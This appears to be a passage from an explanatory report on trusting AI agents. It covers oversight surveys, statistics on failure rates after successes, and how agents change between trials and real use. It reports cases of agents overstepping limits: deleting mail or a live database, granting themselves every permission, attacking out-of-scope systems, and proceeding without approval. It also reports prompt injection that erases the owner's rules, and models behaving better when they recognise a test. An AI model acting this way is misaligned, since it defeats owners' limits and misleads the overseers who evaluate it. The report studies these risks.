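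### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A review of finished code can miss things the agent did along the way, such as deleting a file or reading a password, because these may leave no trace in the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about both reviewing finished code and checking the agent's actions as it works. The survey ran in August and September 2026, and half of the developers used coding agents every day.

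Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, not a significant difference. Developers most often approved connections to the internet and to outside tools without close review. They were most careful about access to passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% of all respondents still often approved it without close review.

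Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers compensated with other precautions when they gave an agent more freedom, though such precautions might have made the extra freedom reasonable. Developers who granted more autonomy in a given type of work tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

Knowing about the dangers did not make users more careful either. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because the heaviest users probably hear about the most problems. In the AutoCAMS experiments, too, a general warning had much less effect than an actual failure.

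On average, the type of work had a small effect on how much autonomy developers gave agents. The effect should be large if people matched autonomy to the stakes. Just over half of developers gave agents high autonomy in testing, compared with 39% in security and compliance. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in autonomy, and differences between types of work for about 2%. Some of the remaining 70% may come from individual developers adjusting to the work in their own ways, which an average across everyone would hide.

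Other answers suggest that developers are still supervising. Some 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They did so mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a bad approach (54%), and less often because it was about to run a risky command (34%). Similar corrections may explain many of the interruptions in Anthropic's data. Steering the work this way takes attention, but developers who are watching whether the agent is heading in the right direction may not also check whether a particular command is safe.

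The survey relies on people's own accounts of their habits. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can be sensible, and the survey cannot distinguish these approvals from reckless ones.

### The shortcuts people describe

Interviews help explain how conscientious programmers end up approving work they haven't examined. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, conducted in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

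Many of these developers planned the work with the agent and later assumed that it had followed the plan. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although they knew this depended on the quality of the tests. They also skimmed summaries and explanations for anything odd. In areas they did not know, they tended to trust the agent because they had little choice. One had released a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

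Each shortcut saves time as long as its assumption holds. With the planted defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, for example, passing checks proved very little. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is probably the riskiest habit, because the user gives up most of her checking where she is least able to recognise a bad result. The research on self-confidence would also predict this habit.

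Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more output than anyone can read. Some of the developers adjusted their shortcuts to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that other systems would depend on, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

Hardly any of the 17 participants watched their agents work, whereas 57% of respondents in the later survey said they did. The researchers suspect that their participants saw no need to watch because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Longer tasks in 2026 may have made watching more worthwhile. Survey respondents may also overstate how much they watch.

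In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, 31.8% said they stepped back after an agent had performed reliably, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike.

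Time pressure was another reason, besides success, for checking less. One user with three hours to deliver a piece of work said they would read nothing and only test at the end whether it ran. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, because the approvals may only mean that users are tired or in a hurry.

Other answers in the same survey are more favourable. Of those surveyed, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they had not expected. If they do what they say, much of what they skip is low-risk. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one participant saved close checking for high-value work, while another said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

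### Skilled delegation or declining scrutiny?

One view is that experienced users have learned where an agent needs watching and now focus their attention there. Another is that they check less after each success, even in places that still need checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) state the second view most strongly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of AI weakens the abilities that supervision requires.

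Much of their evidence comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation. Their evidence on coding agents includes the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues found, but Passi worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent. The shortcuts are evidence that people don't check everything, not that they have lost the ability to check. The colonoscopy studies measured loss of ability directly, and their results conflicted.

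The two accounts may each be right about a different part of supervision. Skilled delegation describes quite well how experienced users steer agents. They interrupt more, mostly because the agent has misunderstood them, and people who know the task get more from each request. Declining scrutiny better describes how they handle permission prompts. Testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had seen, and developers who granted more autonomy said they looked less closely.

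Evidence is scarcest for silent defects, where over-trust is likely to do the most harm. Only the experiment with 36 programmers measured how often people catch them, and it found no benefit from experience with agents. If skilled delegation were the full explanation, a larger study should find some benefit, because people who have learned where agents go wrong should be better at finding the mistakes.

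Whether users check too little also depends on the stakes. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents of many kinds and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is roughly right, most actions approved without being read do little harm, and checking less is usually reasonable. But a user could still be dangerously careless about the irreversible 0.8%, and the averages would not show it.

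Existing records could help separate these explanations. A company could trace bugs and security problems back to the agent's work that introduced them, then check whether staff let more through as they gained experience, using newer colleagues' work with the same version of the agent as a comparison. It could do the same with interruptions, by recording how many stopped an error that would otherwise have reached users.

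For a stronger test, researchers could follow the same people for six months, keep the agent unchanged, and insert harmless simulated faults at random times in both trivial and important work. Skilled delegators would miss more faults in the trivial work over time but still catch those in the important work, while people whose scrutiny was declining would miss more of both.

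## What a run of successes can show about the failure rate

How closely users need to check an agent's work depends partly on how often it fails, and many users estimate that from a trial in which it never failed. But a short run of successes is compatible with a high failure rate, even in the most favourable case, where real use is just more work under the same conditions as the trial.

### The limit after no failures

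Let *p* be the chance that an action fails, and suppose that each action succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that *n* actions in a row all succeed is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is roughly 3/*n* unless *n* is very small. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged doctors and surgeons to remember this "rule of three" whenever they read about an operation with no complications so far.

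| Clean actions in a row | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 5,000 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 1,294 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 475 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 148 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |

The 9.5% limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. An agent with 30 clean runs may fail far less often than that, but the runs alone aren't enough to tell an excellent agent from one that fails almost one time in ten.

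Whether a 9.5% failure rate matters depends on the stakes. At that rate, fixing errors adds an average of about six seconds per action if each error takes one minute to fix, and 57 minutes if each takes ten hours.

Some statisticians object that the rule leaves out what people knew before the trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommends combining the run of successes with that earlier knowledge. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the rule's pessimistic estimates compound when someone combines several risks.

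This is a fair objection, because an agent's user often does know more. Suppose other people's experience of the same work amounts to one failure in 1,000 actions. Adding her own 30 clean actions makes it one in 1,030. (This is the same arithmetic as in the Beta model of felt trust, with counted actions in place of feelings.) Her estimate is now far below 9.5% and may well be better, but almost all of it comes from other people's experience rather than her own trial.

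### Repeats that add little

The formula gives every action full weight only if the results are independent of each other. Thirty newsletters from the same sender don't meet that condition, because an agent that handles the first correctly will probably handle them all correctly.

When an agent repeats a task, its runs often all succeed or all fail. METR runs an agent about six times on each of its test tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

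If repeats always gave the same result, six runs on each of five tasks would amount to five tests, and the upper limit would be 45% instead of 9.5%. Real repeats vary somewhat, so the standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* measures how alike the results of those runs are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on its mixed tasks, *ρ* is about 0.67, so 30 runs count as about seven independent runs and the limit is about 35%. The correction is rough when there are no failures, and easy jobs may behave differently. Still, a user learns more about the failure rate from 30 different jobs than from five jobs done six times each.

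### The effect of volume

Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 actions. It has a 97% chance of completing 30 trial actions without a failure (0.999^30). Over 5,000 real actions, it will fail about five times on average and has a more than 99% chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.999^5000). An email agent that handles 50 messages a day reaches 5,000 in 100 days.

If 1,000 people ran that small trial, about 970 of them would see no failures, and most of those would meet one later, even if they were careful and the agent got no worse. Each person would have needed a trial of about 3,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

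These figures also assume that failures are independent of each other. Suppose the same failures come in bursts of 50, as they might if an agent lost an instruction and got message after message wrong. A burst would start only about once in 50,000 actions. Over 5,000 actions, the user would have a 10% chance of hitting a burst and a 90% chance of seeing no failures at all. Her trial of 30 would be even less likely to reveal the problem.

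### Where testing alone stops being practical

Rarer failures require longer tests. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how long for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The fatality rate for American drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars had a rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

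By the same method, a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. A much larger fleet would cover that distance sooner, but probably by carrying the public, who would then be part of the test. Minor crashes are more common than deaths, so a company can measure their rate in far fewer miles.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had described the same barrier for software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). The target for the most critical aircraft software was less than one failure in a billion hours (more than 100,000 years). They showed that if someone starts with no view about a system's reliability and then sees it run for some number of hours without failure, they can conclude only that it has an even chance of running that long again without failing.

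A similar rule applies to separate actions. If a user initially considers every failure rate equally likely and then sees *n* successes, the chance that the next *m* actions all succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 30 successes, that chance is 51% for the next 30 actions and 0.6% for the next 5,000.

Few users need an agent to be nearly as reliable as an aircraft. To support a claim that an email agent makes at most one wrong deletion in 1,000 actions, a user needs to see about 3,000 reasonably varied actions without one, which takes two months at 50 actions a day. For a rate of one in 100,000, she needs 300,000 actions, which would take 16 years at that pace. Somewhere between those two rates, testing the agent by herself becomes impractical, and she has to rely on other evidence or make the failure less harmful.

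### Longer tasks

Agents also attempt single tasks that would take a person hours, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it. METR measures how well agents do on such tasks by their *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is likely to complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The agent is usually several times faster than that person.

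*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software tasks, time horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Nobody would leave important work to an agent that fails half the time, so users need to know how it does on shorter tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human minutes, however far it has got. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the time horizon *h* is its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is

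0.5^(*t*/*h*)

An agent with a 27-hour horizon should complete 97% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 27-hour tasks and 25% of 54-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

If results on different tasks are independent, this agent has a 77% chance of completing ten one-hour tasks in a row. A user who sees that happen may feel ready to hand over a 27-hour project, but the agent has only a 50% chance of completing it because a longer project has more chances to go wrong.

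### Does the constant-hazard model fit?

Ord's model fits the data only roughly. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

Ord abandoned the constant-hazard model in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter, *k*, that lets the failure rate change with task length. The rate is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as tasks get longer when *k* is lower. Every AI model tested had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6.

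*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating. The agent succeeds by winning a single match against the task, rather than by getting through each minute without failing. In the simplest version, the chance of success is *h*/(*h* + *t*). The table applies all three formulas to a 27-hour horizon.

| Task length (human time) | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Difficulty rating |
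|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| 8 hours | 81% | 72% | 77% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 54 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 16 minutes |

The choice of formula matters little near the horizon but a lot for short tasks that agents usually complete, where people try agents out and then stop watching them. With the Weibull curve, an agent fails on about one in eleven one-hour tasks instead of one in forty. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR doesn't report them because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

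Ord takes the low *k* to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Zhao proves that METR's curve can't establish this. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones. The combined curve then flattens, even if the agent's chance of failing never changes during any single task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

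Zhao also tested whether the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps by themselves. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, ran 100 chains of simple arithmetic eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when the chain continued to step 48. A second model showed a larger drop. In both models, the largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Arithmetic chains are very different from agents' work, but if agents behave similarly, success on a short task overstates how well they will do even the first part of a long one.

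The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes. A user who moves her agent from three-minute jobs to half-hour jobs may therefore see almost no drop in its success rate. The next tenfold step, to five hours, is much harder, though she could reasonably expect it to go just as well.

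The horizons are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied to the 27-hour figure, the true horizon could be between 12 and 62 hours. Even under the constant-hazard model, the failure rate on one-hour tasks could then be between 1% and 6%.

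A horizon measured on one kind of task may not hold for another. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. A 27-hour horizon with a constant hazard would imply a success rate of 90% or more, though that horizon was measured on different tasks and agents.

### Why short clean records convince people

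People tend to expect a small sample to resemble the population it came from. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this in *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971). They asked 84 people at meetings of psychologists to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a statistically significant result, and to estimate the probability that a further group of ten would give a significant result by itself. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable answer was about 48%, and only nine people answered between 40% and 60%.

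These respondents used statistics in their work, so familiarity with data did little to prevent the mistake. They were asked about significance tests, not about predicting failures from a run of successes, but their mistake is very similar to that of a user who treats 30 good results as representative of how the agent performs.

Rare failures are particularly easy to discount. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), by Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev, compared two ways of learning about risks. Fifty students read descriptions of gambles. Another fifty learned about them by clicking two buttons, each of which showed a random outcome of one gamble. They could click as often as they liked before making a choice that counted.

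One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. The gamble was chosen by 36% of people who read a description of the odds and 72% of those who learned by clicking on the options to see outcomes. The second group typically stopped after about 15 clicks across both options. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss.

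Craig Fox and Liat Hadar replied in 2006 that the students had simply drawn unlucky samples, and that their choices made sense given what they had seen. Christoph Ungemach, Nick Chater and Neil Stewart tested this in 2009 by giving people samples that contained the rare outcome exactly as often as its probability implied. The difference between choices made from description and from experience shrank but did not disappear. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues put the average difference at about ten percentage points, much smaller than in the problem above.

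The dispute hardly matters for a user whose trial had no failures, because she has seen none that she could underweight. It matters more for a long-time user who has seen one or two. If Fox and Hadar are right, months of varied use should give her a nearly correct view of the risk. But if people also give too little weight to rare events they have seen, she may be overconfident even after a long and representative record.

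A run of successes may also include near misses, events that could have ended badly but by luck did not. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied these in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. People rated a manager whose mission had narrowly escaped failure about as highly as one whose mission had gone well, and much more highly than one whose mission had failed, although all three had made the same decisions. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew of earlier near misses took the risk more often, even though everyone had the same figures for the chance of damage.

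An agent has a near miss of this kind when it deletes a folder that happens to have a backup. Suppose this happens in one of a user's 30 runs, and the other 29 succeed. If she counts it as a success, the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. If she counts it as a failure, her best single estimate of the rate is one in 30, and the upper limit rises to about 15%.

She could also count too many events as near misses. Oddities that look like obvious warnings after an accident may be just as common in systems that never fail. A near miss should count when the agent's action was wrong and only luck prevented the harm, which excludes clumsy wording or a slow start.

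## What changes when an agent moves from a trial to real use

A trial without failures puts an upper limit on an agent's failure rate only under the conditions of that trial. Real use usually brings longer sessions, stranger inputs, wider permissions and less attention from the owner, and each of these can raise the rate.

| What changes | What a small trial often lacks | What real use adds | What can stop working |
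|---|---|---|---|
| Session length | Enough text to fill the context window | Compaction, often repeated | Instructions typed into the chat, such as "ask first" |
| Inputs | Varied wording and text from strangers | Rephrased requests, hidden commands | The separation between the owner's instructions and other text |
| Permissions | A harmful action within reach | Passwords, live data, permanent deletion | The agent's restraint |
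| Supervision | Any need to stop the agent | Fast actions while the owner is away | Stop commands and requests for approval |
| Software | A change of version | New models, tools and settings | The trial's record as a guide |
| Realism | Surroundings that look real | Surroundings the model doesn't take for a test | Good behaviour that depended on recognising the test |

### How an instruction disappears

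A language model keeps no memory of its own between the steps of a session. At each step, the software around it sends the session's text again, including the owner's requests, the emails the agent has opened and the results of its commands. All of this has to fit in the context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or parts of words). Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how most coding agents make room when the window fills. In an inbox, the same process could go like this:

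1. The owner asks for suggestions and tells the agent not to act until she says so.
2. The agent works through the mail, and every message it opens adds text.
3. When the text reaches a set share of the window, usually 90% to 95%, the software prompts a model to summarise the work so far.
4. The software discards the old text and continues from the summary. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes, later steps receive only the compacted version.
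5. If the summary describes the job as clearing out promotional mail and omits the owner's condition, the agent has a clear goal and no instruction to wait.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what the session will need next. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what is needed to continue the task but may drop the rules, which are needed "only to continue correctly". In their experiments, summaries lost rules even though the prompt included an explicit instruction to keep lasting constraints.

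Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated Yue's situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They asked the agent to suggest deletions and told it "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, they sent a scripted message telling it to continue but not approving any deletions, and it deleted mail in 30 of the sessions.

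The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the instruction survived (8%). Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the total number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The sessions combined 20 random starting points with five ways of saying "continue", so they amount to fewer than 100 independent tests. The results make Yue's diagnosis more plausible but can't confirm what happened in her inbox.

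### How often instructions survive

Estimates of how often instructions survive compaction vary widely. In their main tests, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into transcripts of about 100,000 tokens, and the compacted text kept an average of 17% of them. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% survived the next compaction.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each study tested. Wang and colleagues mainly tested open models, often on long transcripts made by joining separate conversations, and they counted only constraints on how the agent should work or respond. Salle and colleagues also counted specifications of what to build. The summaries lost only 6% of those specifications, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Even in the more favourable study, then, an instruction like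 "ask first" is among the kinds most likely to be lost.

The amount of text also affects how much information survives compaction. In one set of agent transcripts, Wang and colleagues found that retention reached about 90% when the compactor had 10,000 tokens to summarise, and fell as the text grew towards 100,000. A tester who forces compaction early in a short session may therefore see higher retention than she would in real use.

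Long sessions can also go through compaction many times. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, the tenth about two and the thirtieth 2.65. Each new summary builds on the last, so a lost rule stays lost unless someone repeats it. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Newer models may write better summaries, but a user would have to test the model she uses.

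### From a lost rule to a broken one

A lost instruction does harm only if the agent then does what the instruction forbade. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models with nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke the rule while it was visible, but after one compaction the models broke it in 30% of episodes. In a check on five of the models, they broke the rule in 38% of cases where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it.

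Chen also ruled out text length as the cause of violations in one model, GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule in a long, uncompacted session. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The overall rates depend on the set-up, though. Chen used very short summaries, and in a separate test, cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7% to 28%.

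Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of widely shared safety norms by only 6. Models often follow such norms, like not disclosing a customer's social security number, without being told. The effect also depended on where the rule was stored. In a test with three models, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software preserved, but raised them by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary instruction from the user.

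An instruction can also become less effective without compaction. Chen cites work by Gamage (2026), who found that models become worse at obeying prohibitions as a conversation gets longer, even when the prohibition is still in the text. A larger context window would delay compaction but might not prevent this decline.

### The same task, done again or worded differently

An agent may not repeat its success even if conditions stay the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline customer service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times.

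For a task that the agent completes in a share *p* of its attempts, the researchers calculated consistency as

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 for consistency. One that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. All the models scored low on this rather strict measure. Agents that could do a task often failed at it on some attempts.

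Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each request in five ways without changing its meaning. Many models did worse with the new wording, although the latest were generally somewhat better. Most still did well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the tools' data. If a user always words a request the same way in her trial, a colleague who words it differently could therefore get a poorer result.

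Repeated success is informative even when an agent is inconsistent, because successes tend to cluster on particular tasks, as they did in METR's repeated runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an older test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail customer service tasks on a single try and 25% on all eight tries, far more than the roughly 2% expected if the attempts were independent. Repeated trials can help a user find the tasks an agent does dependably, but they are weaker evidence about similar tasks.

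### Text written by someone else

The mail in a test inbox usually comes from the owner or from senders she chose, but anyone can write to a real inbox, including people who want to misuse the agent. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides commands in an email, web page or file, hoping the agent will obey them as if they came from its owner.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, used 1,810 selected attacks. When an attacker had 15 attempts, the estimated chance that at least one succeeded was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary mail contains far fewer and mostly cruder attacks, so these are not failure rates for everyday use. But even a long trial doesn't measure this risk if it contains no hostile text.

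Hostile text can also make compaction drop the owner's rule. Chen put a command to omit the rule into material that the agent would later summarise. GLM-5.1 broke no rules after ordinary compaction but broke them in 22% of episodes under this attack. The owner might not notice, because the attack removes an instruction instead of adding a suspicious one.

### Wider permissions and permanent actions

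People often make a trial safe by keeping dangerous actions out of the agent's reach. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can also make the trial uninformative. In 1,800 simulated runs, five models did legitimate jobs, including sorting a mailbox and managing a database, that they could always finish by permitted means. The researchers varied whether the agent was under pressure, whether its summary left out the limits on its authority, and whether a forbidden action was available.

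When the summary omitted the limits and a forbidden action was available, agents took such an action in 55% of runs in six kinds of work and 62% in ten others. They never overstepped when no forbidden action was available, or in a matching set of 250 runs where one was available but the researchers had restored the limits. Because the researchers removed the limits on purpose, the figures don't measure how often summaries drop instructions. They do imply that an agent without a delete command could lose the instruction "don't delete" on the first day of a trial and still finish with a perfect record.

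Agents sometimes widen permissions themselves. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, simulating the results of the model's actions. It flagged 34 responses, or about one in 1,600, for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes under certain conditions. The model gave the helper every available permission in three connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions.

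How clearly the owner states an agent's limits can greatly affect whether the agent stays within them. In the same system card, the UK's AI Security Institute reports on simulated cybersecurity exercises in which GPT-6 Astra could attack systems that were not part of the assignment. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a small trial, the agent may have no occasion to cross a limit, so the owner may not learn that the limit needs stating.

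The best-known incident of this kind happened in July 2025, when a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a founder's business during a freeze on changes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in an analysis of 695 incidents. The agent afterwards reported that it had acted without permission, and the founder learned of the deletion only when it was complete. The agent evidently still had the power to delete the database, so the freeze worked only if the agent obeyed it.

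Earlier success may have contributed, but the evidence is indirect. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the agent had been judged capable in internal assessments, which could explain why its maker trusted it with such work. Windows Central reports that the deletion happened during a 12-day experiment, so the founder may also have had time to gain confidence in the agent. The founder let it near live data, which suggests trust, although the freeze suggests that the founder was still cautious.

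Rabanser and colleagues describe a similar gap with OpenAI's Operator agent, which also did well in internal assessments but in 2025 made a purchase without getting the user's confirmation. Success in those assessments plausibly affected OpenAI's decision to release it. The user may have trusted the confirmation step more than the agent's judgement, in which case a record of sensible purchases would have been irrelevant.

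### Stop commands and unanswered questions

An owner whose trial went well may never have tried to stop the agent, so she may not know how much it can do before a stop command takes effect. If an agent deletes one message a second and takes three minutes to stop, it will delete 180 messages in that time. The same agent would empty a test inbox of 50 messages within a minute, so the slow stop control would hardly matter there.

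A stop order typed into the chat is part of the session's text, so compaction could presumably remove it like any other instruction. Ying and colleagues cover this danger in a scenario where an agent preparing a software release is forbidden to publish it after a signal to stop. An owner who tests the stop command only at the start of a short session wouldn't discover this problem.

Requests for approval can fail in real use because the owner, who is often at her desk during a trial, may be asleep. In the UK institute's exercises, GPT-6 Astra often asked the user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. Seeing an agent ask for permission is therefore weaker evidence than seeing it wait for an answer, although these were hard cases in a simulation and don't show how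 often an email agent would go ahead without one.

### Updates after the trial

A trial tests a particular combination of model, software and settings, and any of these may change the following week. An update can improve an agent overall while making it worse in one respect. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, but more flags for searching for credentials such as passwords. The new model might be riskier for an owner who keeps passwords where the agent can read them.

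The owner may not notice the relevant change. Chen let one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. Each condition had only 15 episodes, but the difference is large. A company that switched to a cheaper summariser could change how well an agent obeys its owner without changing the model that acts on the summaries.

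Rabanser and colleagues note that organisations also move their databases and change their data formats. Most of the agents they tested handled format changes well, so these may cause less trouble than a new model or summariser. Rabanser and colleagues still recommend repeating tests over time, because reliability can decline without anyone noticing.

### When the model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that leading models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance, and that models that mention being tested often behave more safely. If an agent behaves better in a trial because it recognises the test, it will behave worse in real use than the trial suggested.

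AI models often recognise safety tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, found that GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. When OpenAI replayed real coding tasks, the rate of expressed awareness was 9.6%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, though several different models had produced the original work.

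These figures count only what appeared in the model's written reasoning, which can omit a suspicion of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that signals inside the model indicated such a suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that misaligned behaviour increased when Anthropic suppressed such signals.

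Recognising a test can make a model more careful or less careful, depending on what it takes the test to measure. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, an open model, on requests from a safety benchmark. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability than when it treated it as a test of safety. This was a correlation, but inserting such thoughts into the model's reasoning also changed its answers, with a gap of about 22 points in the main comparison.

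Anthropic said it would not report full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for the same reason.

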